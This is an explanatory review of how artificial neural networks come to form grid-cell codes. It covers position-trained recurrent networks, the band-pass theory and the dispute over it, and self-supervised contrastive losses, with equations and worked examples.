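# Grid-cell codes from geometric losses and from sensory prediction

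## Grid cells and the three kinds of training signal

Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves about. The places where one cell fires cluster at the corners of equilateral triangles that tile the whole floor. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region next to the hippocampus. May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and their co-workers described them in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (2005). The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when the animal is at one particular place in a room. John O'Keefe discovered them in 1971. O'Keefe and the Mosers shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for finding cells that make up "a positioning system in the brain" (Nobel Assembly, *Press release*, 2014).

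Since 2018, researchers have found that artificial neural networks can also develop grid-like units without a built-in lattice. Some networks train on the true position of a simulated animal, some on a geometric rule that the position code must obey, and one, from 2026, only on predicting the next sensory input. If sensory prediction is enough, an animal could acquire a geometric code for space without starting from any measure of distance.

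### A repeating code for a position that does not repeat

*The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* explains that in a small laboratory enclosure, a place cell typically has one or two firing fields (patches of floor where it is active), while a grid cell has many evenly spaced ones. Three quantities describe the lattice these fields form. In *A Survey of Entorhinal Grid Cell Properties*, Kerdels and Peters (2018) define spacing as the distance between neighbouring points, orientation as the angle between the lattice and a fixed reference line, and phase as the lattice's displacement relative to that of another, similar cell. Neighbouring grid cells share a spacing and an orientation but differ in phase.

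A module is a group of grid cells that share the same scale and orientation. *The entorhinal grid map is discretized* (2012) reports recordings of up to 186 grid cells from a single rat, which fell into a small number of modules with distinct scales and orientations. The whole study covered 968 grid cells from 15 animals, and Kerdels and Peters note that every animal showed the modular arrangement. Norwegian SciTech News reported that the researchers were confident of at least four modules, had clear evidence of a fifth and thought there might be as many as ten.

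A grid cell's activity is the same at every point of its lattice, so one cell's firing cannot show which of those points the animal is at. Adding cells from the same module does not help, because their lattices are shifted copies of one another with the same spacing. Two places one lattice step apart therefore produce the same activity in every cell of the module. *Locations in the Neocortex* calls the activity of a single module ambiguous for this reason. Place cells with one field each do not have this problem.

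Together, modules with different spacings can remove the ambiguity. If one module's activity repeats every 40 cm along a straight track and another's repeats every 50 cm, their combined activity repeats only every 200 cm. A third module with a suitable spacing extends the range further.

The repetition also lets the circuit use one rule to update the code throughout the environment. Within a module, a 10 cm step north always moves the activity from a given cell to the same other cell, whichever lattice point the animal started from. If each cell instead had several fields scattered at random, the update would depend on which combination of cells was active, and the circuit would need a separate transition for each combination.

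A model of grid cells should reproduce four facts from the recordings:

- Single cells have hexagonal tuning. Each firing field has six nearest neighbours at about the same distance, which is why the literature calls the same lattice both triangular and hexagonal.
- Within a module the patterns are shifted copies of one another, without rotation, and the shifts cover all the possible phases.
- One animal has several modules, each with its own lattice.
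- Some cells respond jointly to grid position and heading: they fire at their lattice points mainly when the animal's head faces a certain way. These are conjunctive cells. In their analysis of recordings from mice, *Bayesian inference of grid cell firing patterns using Poisson point process models* (2023), the researchers counted a neuron as conjunctive if it passed one threshold for grid structure and another for head direction.

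Conjunctive cells suggest a mechanism in which a cell active at the current position and heading could pass activity to the grid cell whose lattice is shifted slightly in that direction.

### Recurrent networks and path integration

That mechanism would carry out path integration, which *Path integration and the neural basis of the ‘cognitive map’* (McNaughton, Battaglia and colleagues, 2006) describes as encoding relative location by integrating linear and angular self-motion, without reference to external cues. An animal that walks 3 m east and then 4 m north is 5 m from its start, and in principle it can work this out with its eyes shut. Grid cells keep updating in the dark. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* adds that when the animal returns to a place, the same grid cells in a module are active, whatever route it took.

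Most models of this process are recurrent neural networks, in which the activity at one time step feeds back as input to the next. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, use an update rule that several earlier grid-cell models share. In vector form it is

h(t+1) = (1 − α) h(t) + α [W φ(h(t)) + B u(t) + b].

Here h(t) is the hidden state, a list with one number for each unit in the network. The function φ turns it into firing rates, and the matrix W holds the strengths of the recurrent connections between units. The external input u(t), for example a velocity or a set of sensory readings, enters through the matrix B, and b is a constant offset. The number α sets how fast the old state fades. When α is near 0, the state changes slowly, and when α is 1, the old state affects the new one only through the recurrent connections. Training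 adjusts the weights, chiefly W and B, to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from what the modeller wants.

Path integration fits this scheme directly. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, treat the activities of all the grid cells at position x as a single vector. Writing that vector as g(x), a movement Δx must turn it into the vector for the new position:

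g(x + Δx) = F(g(x), Δx),

where F is the recurrent network. The network applies F once for each movement. To read out the position at the end, Xu and colleagues compare the resulting vector with a stored readout vector for every candidate place and choose the best match.

A hidden state depends on everything the network has received so far, so it can be written as g(x), a function of position alone, only if all routes to x lead to the same state. Researchers usually handle differences between visits by averaging. They divide the arena into small bins and take the mean of a unit's activity over all visits to each bin. The result is the unit's rate map, and physiologists make the same kind of map from the spikes of a real neuron. This average can look orderly even when the activity varies a good deal from one visit to the next.

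### The grid score

Whether a rate map shows a grid is partly a matter of judgement, and the standard way to put a number on it is the grid score. Kerdels and Peters give the procedure. The first step is to correlate the rate map with copies of itself shifted by every possible distance and direction, which gives a second map, the autocorrelogram. For a grid cell this has a central peak with six others around it. The analyst masks out everything except the ring of six peaks, rotates the ring and correlates it with the unrotated original. If r60 stands for the correlation after a rotation of 60°, and so on, then

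grid score = min(r60, r120) − max(r30, r90, r150).

A triangular lattice matches itself when rotated by 60° or 120°, but not by 30°, 90° or 150°. The score is therefore the lower of the correlations at 60° and 120° minus the highest of the correlations at the other three angles. A square lattice matches itself at 90°, so r90 is large and the score is negative. The score can range from −2 to +2, as Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) state for their own network in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*.

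Suppose a unit has r60 = 0.62, r120 = 0.55, r30 = 0.22, r90 = −0.10 and r150 = 0.18. Its score is 0.55 − 0.22 = 0.33. Whether it counts as a grid cell depends on the study's threshold. Wang and colleagues would accept it in their main analysis, where the threshold is 0.3, and in their comparison of many training settings, where they lower it to 0.1. Xu and colleagues would reject it, since they require more than 0.37. Physiologists' thresholds also vary. *Bayesian inference of grid cell firing patterns using Poisson point process models* uses 0.4 for mouse neurons. Kerdels and Peters report that Sargolini and colleagues, who introduced the score, accepted anything above zero, and that Wills and colleagues set their threshold at 0.27, the 95th percentile of the scores they got after scrambling the timing of spikes.

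The choice of threshold can change the number of units counted as grid-like almost tenfold. In one trained network of 2,048 units, Wang and colleagues counted 58 grid-like units at a threshold of 0.3 and 542 at 0.1. The larger count includes units whose fields form a triangular pattern in places but are distorted near the walls. Differences in threshold make counts hard to compare across studies, as do the extra conditions that each study imposes. Wang and colleagues, for example, also require at least four firing fields and positive correlations at 60° and 120°. Without the requirement for positive correlations, a map that matched itself poorly at every angle could still get a positive score if the match was slightly better at 60° and 120°.

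Real neurons also don't divide cleanly into grid cells and other cells. Kerdels and Peters describe a study by Krupic and colleagues of 351 cells from seven rats. Of the cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, 65% had spatially periodic firing, but only 48% of those qualified as grid cells. Some cells moved into or out of the grid category between trials in the same environment. Grid cells may be one region of a continuum. If so, a network that produces both clean lattices and irregular periodic patterns is more like the brain than a strict count of its grid cells suggests.

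The score also covers only the first of the four facts, hexagonal tuning. A network could have hundreds of high-scoring units whose lattices all have different orientations, so the units would not form anything like a module.

### What each kind of training supplies about space

The most direct training signal is position. The network receives a sequence of velocities and must output either the coordinates of the simulated animal or the activities of a set of artificial place cells. In both cases the modeller provides the correct output at each step, in a frame of reference fixed to the room. The velocities are usually in the same frame, so the input is "3 cm north" rather than "3 cm forward". Place-cell targets have a shape as well as a location. A common choice is a Gaussian bump that falls off with distance from the cell's preferred place, so the targets also encode how near any two places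 are. Another is a difference of Gaussians, which surrounds an excited centre with an inhibited ring.

A second approach is to write a rule about distances between codes. The loss then compares the network's codes with one another instead of with a correct output. A separation loss penalises similar codes for positions further apart than a set distance, and a path invariance loss penalises different codes at the end of two routes to the same place. Local isometry, also called conformal isometry, concerns small steps. Xu and colleagues write it in the form

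‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ = s‖Δx‖ + o(‖Δx‖),

where the double bars denote length and the last term becomes negligible as the step shrinks. A short step changes the code by s times its length, in whatever direction the animal goes. Such rules need no map of the room. Xu and colleagues point out that their model need only have the heading and length of the steps that connect nearby positions. The modeller has still decided in advance that physical distance should govern distance in the code, and that is a strong piece of geometry to supply.

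Models can combine these signals. Xu and colleagues build local isometry into the network's update by rescaling each velocity, and they also train the network to reproduce Gaussian place-cell activity. The resulting lattices are therefore not evidence that local isometry alone is enough, though the same network without the rescaling developed stripes or other non-hexagonal patterns.

The remaining signal is the next sensory observation. Wang and colleagues give their network a partly masked observation, along with the animal's speed and change of heading, and train it to output the complete observation at the following time step. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual observations, and includes no coordinates, place-cell targets or distances between positions. The data supply spatial information because the simulated sensations vary smoothly across the arena,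 so nearby places produce similar sensations. The speed input also provides the length of each step, but grid-like units still emerged when Wang and colleagues removed the motion input.

Not all training described as "prediction" is of this kind. Fang and colleagues describe their grid-like units as the product of self-supervised motion prediction, without explicit spatial supervision. But their network predicts the animal's future pose from its past velocities. A pose is a position and a heading, so the training supplies a position target, even if the animal's own movements generate it.

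Wang and colleagues suggest that next-observation prediction may be a source of the constraints that other models impose by hand, because it encourages related codes for neighbouring places. Triangular rate maps cannot confirm this, since they describe units one at a time and the rules apply to the code as a whole. The question is whether a network trained only on prediction comes to satisfy the rules that other models write into the loss. With g(x) as its hidden state at position x, that would require three things:

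- Different routes to x end in the same g(x).
- Positions further apart than some set distance have clearly different codes.
- A small step changes the code in proportion to its length, with the same scale s in every direction and, for a uniform map, at every place.

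## Networks trained on position, and what their targets put in

The first recurrent networks to develop grid-like units were trained on the animal's true position. The patterns that emerged depended heavily on how modellers encoded that position as a training target. Some targets led to square lattices, some to hexagonal ones, and many to no lattice, even in networks that tracked position well.

### From square lattices to hexagonal ones

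Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 100 recurrently connected units. At each of 500 time steps, the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction, and two output units had to give its x and y coordinates. The loss combined the squared position error with a penalty on large input and output weights and a penalty on high activity, which represented the energy used in firing. After training, some units had several firing fields on a regular lattice. Others fired along a wall or in parallel bands, and most of the rest had stable but irregular fields.

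Networks trained in square arenas tended to form rectangular grids, while those trained in hexagonal and triangular arenas formed grids closer to triangular. Real grid cells usually form triangular lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have presumably lived in enclosures of other shapes too, and suggested checking whether rats raised in a single square environment develop square grids.

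In the same year, Banino and colleagues published *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, which reported hexagonal grids in a square arena. The network's training targets were place-cell activities instead of coordinates. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gated memory, received velocities and fed a separate layer of units, which predicted the place-cell activities. The grid-like units were in this layer and had no connections with one another. During training, dropout switched off a random half of the layer's units at a time.

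Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, compared these units with smoothed random noise, which has blobs of similar size, some of which line up hexagonally by chance. The units' grid scores were no higher than those of the noise. The network also failed outside its training arena. When the simulated animal walked past where a removed wall had stood, the units' activity usually stayed at the value it had reached there.

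The same group had already found a pattern in these results in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019). They trained three very different networks in a simulated box 2.2 m wide: a simple recurrent network, a version of Banino and colleagues' LSTM, and a single-layer network from Dordek and colleagues (2016). The single-layer network received place-cell activity directly and learned its principal components, the patterns that best reconstruct the data. With broad Gaussian place cells, all three developed square grids. With a difference-of-Gaussians target, they developed irregular patterns that only occasionally looked hexagonal. When Sorscher and colleagues kept this target and also penalised or prevented negative values, all three developed regular hexagonal grids.

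Dordek and colleagues had seen the same change from square to hexagonal grids when they made their principal component analysis non-negative. Their network has no velocity input and does not path integrate, so a network can develop a hexagonal lattice without learning path integration.

The 2023 recurrent network had 4,096 units and 512 place-cell outputs. Sorscher and colleagues made its activity non-negative by replacing the hyperbolic tangent, which gives values between −1 and 1, with a function that sets every negative value to zero. A small penalty on the recurrent weights helped the network keep track of position beyond the walls. Removing the units with the highest grid scores made its position estimates much worse, while removing those with the lowest scores had little effect. The grid units therefore seem to contribute to path integration in this network, but that doesn't explain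 why their firing patterns are hexagonal.

### The band-pass effect

The explanation that Sorscher and colleagues gave starts from a problem common to all three networks: the hidden units must reproduce the place-cell activities through a single layer of weights. Consider one hidden unit. Let g be its rate map, written as a list of activities at every position and scaled to length 1. Let P be a table with a row for each position and a column for each place cell. Reconstructing P as accurately as possible from g then amounts to maximising

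gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ.

The entry of Σ for two positions measures how similar the place-cell activity is at those positions. If identical place cells cover the floor evenly, this similarity depends only on the displacement between the two positions. The best patterns for such a matrix are, apart from effects at the walls, plane waves: parallel stripes of high and low activity with a fixed direction and frequency. A wave of spatial frequency k achieves the value

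λ(k) = |p̂(k)|²,

where p is the tuning curve of one place cell (its activity at each displacement from its centre) and p̂ is the Fourier transform of p. In other words, a wave is useful for reconstructing the target to the extent that the target already contains that frequency.

For a Gaussian place cell of width σ, p̂(k) is proportional to exp(−σ²k²/2), which falls steadily as k increases, so the target has no preferred period. The most useful pattern is uniform activity, followed by the slowest waves that fit in the box. In a square box these run parallel to the walls, and two of them at right angles add up to a square lattice. The box therefore determines the lattice's period and orientation.

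A difference of Gaussians behaves differently. Suppose the excited centre has width σ_E, the inhibited surround has the larger width σ_I, and their total weights are equal. Then

p̂(k) ∝ exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − exp(−σ_I²k²/2).

At k = 0 the two terms cancel, and at high frequencies both vanish. The power is greatest in between, at

k*² = 2 ln(σ_I²/σ_E²) / (σ_I² − σ_E²).

With a centre of 12 cm and a surround of 24 cm, k* is about 0.080 radians per cm, which corresponds to a wave that repeats every 78 cm. Doubling both widths doubles that distance. Through this band-pass effect, the target favours patterns in a middle range of frequencies, which the modeller sets by choosing the widths.

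The target still favours no direction, so waves at frequency k* are equally useful in every direction, as is any mixture of them. This explains the irregular patterns the networks developed without a non-negativity constraint. To see what the constraint adds, Sorscher and colleagues approximated the penalty on negative activity by a polynomial in g. Its cubic term favours sets of three waves whose wave vectors (arrows along each wave's direction, with length k) add up to zero. Three arrows of equal length add up to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle. The corresponding stripes cross at 60°, and their crests coincide at the peaks of a hexagonal lattice. In the example above, neighbouring peaks would be about 91 cm apart.

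Comparing the depths of the patterns' troughs gives some intuition for this. If each pattern is scaled so that its root-mean-square activity is 1, a single wave has troughs of −1.41, a square pattern made from two waves has troughs of −2, and the hexagonal pattern made from three waves has troughs of −1.22. The hexagonal pattern therefore needs the smallest upward shift to become non-negative.

This derivation does not include velocity. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledged that their theory explains why the patterns are hexagonal, but not how a trained recurrent network learns to stabilise them and move them as the animal moves. They also showed that Σ plays the same mathematical role as the connections in older attractor models of grid cells, in which modellers hand-wired excitation between nearby neurons and inhibition between more distant ones. They regarded this as unifying the two kinds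 of model, but it can equally be read as a warning, because the centre-surround shape that modellers used to put into the connections now comes in through the target.

### The "No Free Lunch" dispute

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the idea that grid cells emerge naturally from training on path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the network type, activation function, optimiser, target and other settings. A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 cm. Their test for grid cells was lenient, counting a network as possibly having them if even one unit had a grid score above their threshold of 0.8.

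The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those developed anything resembling a grid cell. The 10% is not the chance that an arbitrary path-integrating network has grids.

The share depends on which settings the sweep included, and Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately focused on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

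The breakdown by target is more informative. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep, networks trained on x and y coordinates, on polar coordinates or on Gaussian place cells did not develop grid cells. Lattices appeared with a "difference of softmaxes", a close relative of the difference of Gaussians that divides each of the two bumps by its total over all place cells, so that excitation and inhibition cancel. The earlier papers had described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, while their code used the softmax version. (The 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues does give the softmax formula.)

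The band-pass argument shows why the relative heights of the two bumps matter. If the heights are equal and the surround is twice as wide as the centre, the surround covers four times the area, so inhibition outweighs excitation four to one. The target's power is then greatest at frequency zero. Consistent with this, networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on equal-height targets failed to form grids.

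Power at the right frequency was not enough either. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks on difference-of-Gaussians targets that should have worked according to the theory, and only one had better grid scores than networks trained on the softmax version. Two more runs with that network's settings but different random seeds scored poorly.

Almost all of the successful networks had a single grid period, whereas an animal has several modules with different periods. The networks' period increased with the width of the target. Schaeffer and colleagues made the artificial place cells more realistic by giving them several fields each and a range of field sizes. The networks located the animal as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared.

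Sorscher's group replied in 2022. According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, the group treated the criticism as a charge of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the theory already accounted for the new results. The group also maintained that softmax targets work over a range of widths and that Gaussian targets can produce lattices with suitable settings, and it released code to demonstrate the Gaussian result.

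Schaeffer and colleagues answered that their objection was to the choice of target, and that needing to tune a network was not the issue. They then tested the specific points:

- The new code did produce lattices from Gaussian targets, but they were square, and the network was a more elaborate one similar to Banino and colleagues'. Reducing its dropout, or changing the learning rate or the optimiser, removed the lattices without harming path integration.
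- In the original recurrent network, they tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm and found no grid-like tuning beyond that of filtered noise.
- The reply had varied the softmax width only between 11 and 13 cm. Over 8 to 20 cm, grids appeared at some widths and vanished at others, even with 4,096 units.
- Non-negative activity raised the scores for square symmetry as well as for hexagonal symmetry, and some networks contained both kinds of lattice. The theory had predicted that hexagonal patterns would win.

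The last result weakens the theory as an account of full recurrent networks, but not the mathematics of the simplified problem. Sorscher and colleagues derived the preference for hexagons by assuming a pattern that reconstructs place cells as well as possible under a weak penalty, and a trained network may not reach that optimum.

The theory could still explain grid cells in the brain despite its sensitivity to parameters, since the brain could use the parameters that work. The shape of the target is a much more serious problem. Gaussian curves fit recorded place cells better than differences of Gaussians do, and nobody has observed the inhibited surround that gives the target its preferred frequency. One could instead take the theory to predict that place cells, or some other input to the grid system, must have band-pass correlations, but there is currently no evidence for that link. Schaeffer,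 Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

### Removing the target

In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues removed the supervised targets for two reasons. First, a supervised network picks up whatever statistics its targets contain, so using targets risks putting the grids in by hand. Second, a position target assumes that the animal already has access to its location, when the question is how it learns to keep track of that location.

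Schaeffer and colleagues trained their network without targets, using losses on the codes themselves, including a separation loss and a path invariance loss. This removes the place-cell tuning curve, but a loss on distances between codes can also have a band-pass effect. A network trained to predict its next observation still has a target, which is the sensory input. Sorscher and colleagues noted that any stable spatial responses with the same correlations as their place cells would produce grids. For a network that predicts sensory input, it is therefore worth checking whether the similarity between inputs at different places already has most of its power at one spatial frequency.

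## Contrastive losses that separate places and join paths

Schaeffer and colleagues based the losses for their self-supervised network on what theorists already knew about the grid code. In a code made of several modules, places more than about half the smallest spacing apart have clearly different codes. Two movements made one after the other change the code exactly as their sum would, and all the code vectors have the same length. They turned some of these properties into losses, built others into the network, and checked whether grid cells appeared. Success would show that the properties are enough to produce grids in such a network. It would be much weaker evidence that a brain learns by enforcing them, because the properties were taken from grid cells.

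### Many routes made from the same steps

Each training batch began with a list of 60 random velocities. Each velocity is the movement made in one time step, with an east-west and a north-south component, each between −15 and 15 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues put the list into 130 random orders, which gave 130 routes from the same starting point. The order of the steps doesn't affect their sum, so all the routes also end at the same point. They pass through different places but often come close to one another.

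The training uses a contrastive loss, which makes the codes in some pairs more similar and those in other pairs less similar. The online summary *Self-supervised learning representations of space generates multi-modular grid cells* (2023) compares this training to SimCLR, a method that trains image networks to give similar codes to two distorted versions of one photograph and different codes to different photographs. Shuffling the velocities corresponds to distorting the photograph, since it changes the route but preserves the destination.

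The network has 128 units. It has no position input and no output layer, so the losses apply directly to the units' activities. A second, smaller network converts each velocity v(t) into a full matrix of recurrent weights, and the code is updated by

g(t) = N( W(v(t)) g(t−1) ),

where N sets every negative value to zero and then divides the vector by its length. In a standard recurrent network, W is fixed and velocity is one more input. Here every velocity has its own W, with 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights.

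A step of 10 cm north therefore applies the same operation wherever the simulated animal is. This geometric structure comes from the architecture, before any loss is applied. The code can still depend on the route, because applying the "north" and "east" operations in different orders can give different results. Training has to remove that difference.

The function N matters because the losses measure distances between codes. If code vectors could have any length, the network could push all its codes apart just by increasing its activity. For non-negative codes of length 1, the squared distance between two codes is

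‖g − g′‖² = 2 − 2 g·g′,

which ranges from 0 for identical codes to 2 for codes that have no active units in common.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about why brains use grid cells, notes that a network with a velocity-dependent matrix can never develop conjunctive cells, because velocity acts only through the weights. Matrices that change with every movement are also not very plausible biologically, although the review suggests that a gating mechanism could do the same job.

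### The four losses

Let g and g′ be the codes at any two moments in the batch, and x and x′ the positions at those moments. The two moments can belong to different routes or to the same one. The separation loss is

L_sep = Σ exp( −‖g − g′‖² / 2σ_g² ), summed over pairs with ‖x − x′‖ > σ_x.

Schaeffer and colleagues set the spatial scale σ_x, the distance beyond which the loss applies, to 5 cm. The neural scale σ_g determines how different two codes must be before the loss largely stops pushing them apart. *Actionable Neural Representations* (Dorrell, Latham and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a closely related loss, suggests interpreting this scale as a noise level, since two codes must differ by more than the noise for other neurons to tell them apart.

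With the value that Schaeffer and colleagues used, σ_g = 0.4, the denominator 2σ_g² is 0.32. The cost of one pair is then:

- 1 if the codes are identical
- exp(−0.5/0.32) ≈ 0.21 if their squared distance is 0.5
- exp(−2/0.32) ≈ 0.002 if their squared distance is 2, the maximum

Moving a pair from 0 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.79, while moving it from 0.5 to 2 lowers it by only another 0.21. One pair of distant places with identical codes adds as much to the loss as about 500 pairs whose codes have nothing in common. Because the loss saturates, training mostly acts on places whose codes are still similar. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* connects this saturation to the appearance of several modules.

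The path invariance loss acts on the remaining pairs:

L_inv = Σ ‖g − g′‖², summed over pairs with ‖x − x′‖ < σ_x.

The loss pulls these codes together. It also covers standing still, because the animal's code should stay the same when its position does. The network therefore has to be able to hold its activity steady at every position. Neuroscientists call such a network a continuous attractor.

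The capacity loss involves no positions at all. If ḡ is the average of the 7,800 codes in a batch (130 routes of 60 steps each), then

L_cap = −‖ḡ‖².

Since every code has length 1, this can be rewritten as

L_cap = −1 + ½ × (average of ‖g − g′‖² over all pairs).

Minimising the capacity loss pulls all the codes towards one another, including those of distant places. The name comes from the idea that if the explored area uses little of the space of possible codes, more is left for places the animal has yet to visit. Schaeffer and colleagues call this puzzling, because arguments from information theory usually favour spreading codes out. The capacity loss makes more sense alongside the separation loss, which pushes two codes apart strongly until they are distinguishable and then almost stops. The capacity loss keeps pulling them together, so the codes should end up distinct without being as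 far apart as possible.

The last of the four is the conformal isometry loss, which is the variance of a ratio:

L_iso = Var( ‖g(t) − g(t−1)‖ / ‖v(t)‖ ), taken over steps with 0 < ‖v(t)‖ < σ_x.

Suppose a 4 cm step east changes the code by 0.2 and a 4 cm step north changes it by 0.3. The ratios of code change to distance are 5 and 7.5 per metre, and their variance is about 1.6. The variance would be zero if both steps changed the code by the same amount, whether 0.25 or 0.5, because the loss depends on how much the ratios differ, not on how large they are. The loss counts only short steps, which are about 9% of the total with the velocities described above.

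The full loss is a weighted sum of the four terms. In their settings, Schaeffer and colleagues list weights of 1.0 for separation, 0.1 for path invariance and 0.5 for capacity, but none for isometry. The method's name, Separation-Invariance-Capacity, also leaves out isometry.

### A threshold instead of degrees of nearness

Wang and colleagues describe this kind of training as using "contrastive similarity between nearby positions". The two losses that compare positions take distance into account only through whether the places are within 5 cm of each other, so they do not make codes more similar the closer two places are. If a place 6 cm away and a place 3 m away have codes equally different from the current one, both pairs incur the same separation loss. Likewise, a pair 1 cm apart and a pair 4 cm apart incur the same invariance loss for the same difference in code.

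The loss that Dorrell and colleagues used does take degrees of distance into account. It multiplies the same kind of saturating exponential by a weight

χ = 1 − exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2l² ),

where l is a length that sets the spatial resolution. The weight is 0.12 for places half of l apart, 0.39 at l and 0.86 at 2l, so the pressure to separate two places grows smoothly with the distance between them. Even this weight never pulls codes together. Dorrell and colleagues get consistency between routes from a different source, by requiring that a single matrix for each movement update the code correctly at every position.

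The code changes gradually even though the threshold is sharp, because the two losses conflict. Take three points on a line at 0, 4 and 8 cm. The invariance loss pulls the first code towards the second and the second towards the third, while the separation loss pushes the first and third apart. If every pair of points within 5 cm had identical codes, a chain of such pairs would make the codes identical across the whole floor. To separate distant points, the code has to change within 5 cm, which adds to the invariance loss. A gradual change adds less than a jump, since the invariance loss grows with the square of the difference between codes. The isometry loss also favours even change over short steps.

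In the trained network, the distance between codes rises steeply over roughly the first 5 cm of separation between places and then levels off. The overall distance between two codes therefore indicates whether two places are close, but it barely distinguishes places 50 cm apart from places 2 m apart.

### Modules, larger arenas and a toroidal surface

In Schaeffer and colleagues' main example run, the units formed three modules with clearly different spacings. Most units in each run had periodic rate maps. The researchers varied the two length scales and the weights of the separation, invariance and capacity losses by about a factor of three, and report that several modules appeared robustly across this range. They lacked the computing power for a broader search and give no success rate. They describe the lattices by their periods, orientations and Fourier spectra rather than by grid scores,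 so the results can't be compared directly with counts of grid-like units from other networks.

Getting several modules is an advance on networks trained on place-cell targets, which almost always had a single period. Here nobody chose the number of modules or assigned units to them in advance.

The lattices also extended beyond the area covered in training. Schaeffer and colleagues report that training routes stayed within 1.2 m of the starting point. They tested the network on smoother routes that avoided the walls of arenas 2, 3 and 4 m wide, and the lattice spacings were the same in all three. The 1.2 m limit can't be strict, because about a fifth of routes generated with the published velocity settings should end further away than that. But very few would get as far as the corners of the 4 m arena, 2.8 m from the centre, so most of the generalisation is genuine. It also fits the design,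 because the network applies the same operation for a given velocity at every location. A network trained on place-cell targets has nothing to guide it beyond the area those targets cover.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the activity of a single module. This required many units with the same spacing, but splitting 128 units among three modules left too few in each. They therefore used a different network, trained without the capacity loss, in which most units shared one period. Within this module, the periods and orientations were almost identical and the phases were evenly spread, as they are in animals.

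The codes of this module also lay on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, as expected for a lattice. Since a module's codes repeat after one lattice step, one tile of the floor contains all of them. The tile's left and right edges have the same codes, as do its top and bottom edges. Joining the matching edges turns the tile into a tube and then into a torus. To find this surface in the data, the researchers reduced the 128 activities to six dimensions with principal component analysis and then to three with a nonlinear method. They also projected the activity onto the three directions of the lattice and found a ring for each.

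### What happened when parts were removed

Schaeffer and colleagues retrained the network with individual ingredients missing. Khona and Schaeffer's slides in *A self-supervised learning objective explains the modular organization of grid cells* specify what was missing in each case.

| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Three modules in the example run |
| No isometry loss | Several modules, with sheared lattices closer to squares |
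| No capacity loss | One module |
| No capacity loss, and σ_g reduced to 0.2 or 0.1 | Place-like fields |
| No separation loss | No spatial tuning |
| No path invariance loss | No spatial tuning |
| No shuffling of velocities | No spatial tuning |

Without a separation loss, a network with no spatial information is a perfect solution. If the code is the same everywhere, the invariance loss is zero, the isometry loss is zero because every ratio is zero, and the capacity loss takes its lowest possible value, −1. Without the path invariance loss, different routes to the same place can produce different codes. A place's code can then vary between visits while still differing from the codes of distant places, which satisfies the separation loss, but averaging over visits blurs the rate maps. Removing the shuffling probably has a similar effect, because routes made from different steps meet less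 often, so the invariance loss applies to fewer pairs.

With a smaller neural scale σ_g, two codes can differ less and still have a low separation loss. The loss for a pair falls to 0.1 at a squared distance of 0.74 when σ_g is 0.4, 0.18 when it is 0.2, and 0.05 when it is 0.1. At the smaller scales, neighbouring places can share most of their active units, and broad single fields are good enough. This agrees with the larger place-like fields seen at the smaller value of σ_g. These runs also omitted the capacity loss, so the fair comparison is with the one-module network. They do not show how a smaller neural scale would affect the three-module network.

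The network that developed a single module had kept the saturating separation loss, so saturation was not enough to produce several modules in this set-up.

The main text describes ablations of "each of the three loss terms" (separation, invariance and capacity), which leaves out isometry. The supplement shows rate maps for all 128 units of a network that Schaeffer and colleagues trained without the isometry loss. The network still had several modules, but its lattices were sheared and looked more like squares than hexagons. In most sheared lattices, the code changes faster in some directions than in others, which the isometry loss penalises. The result suggests that the isometry loss helps make the lattices hexagonal and that the modules come from the other ingredients. The supplement shows only one such network, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

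### What an animal would need to know

Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise that their method needs only relative separation, not absolute position. Khona and Schaeffer describe the spatial information in the separation and invariance losses as one coarse-grained bit, whereas supervised training supplies the position at every moment. This is accurate for a single pair of moments, where the bit records whether the two positions are within 5 cm of each other.

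A batch contains about 30 million pairs, however, and together their bits provide a lot of information. Linking two places 1 m apart takes a chain of more than 20 pairs, each less than 5 cm apart. The length of the shortest chain between two places therefore roughly measures the distance between them, and enough such distances determine the layout of the floor, apart from its position and orientation in the room. The velocities supply the orientation. The training thus provides most of the geometry, but not a fixed origin or place-cell tuning curves.

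The more serious difficulty is where the bits come from. In the simulation, the program adds up the velocities along each route to get the positions, then sorts the pairs into near and far. Adding up velocities is path integration, so the network learns path integration from a training signal that already requires it. An animal that could produce the signal would not need to learn from it. Schaeffer and colleagues call their learning problem "developmentally plausible". That seems right insofar as the problem doesn't require place-cell targets, but an animal would still need some independent way of telling which moments it spent in the same place.

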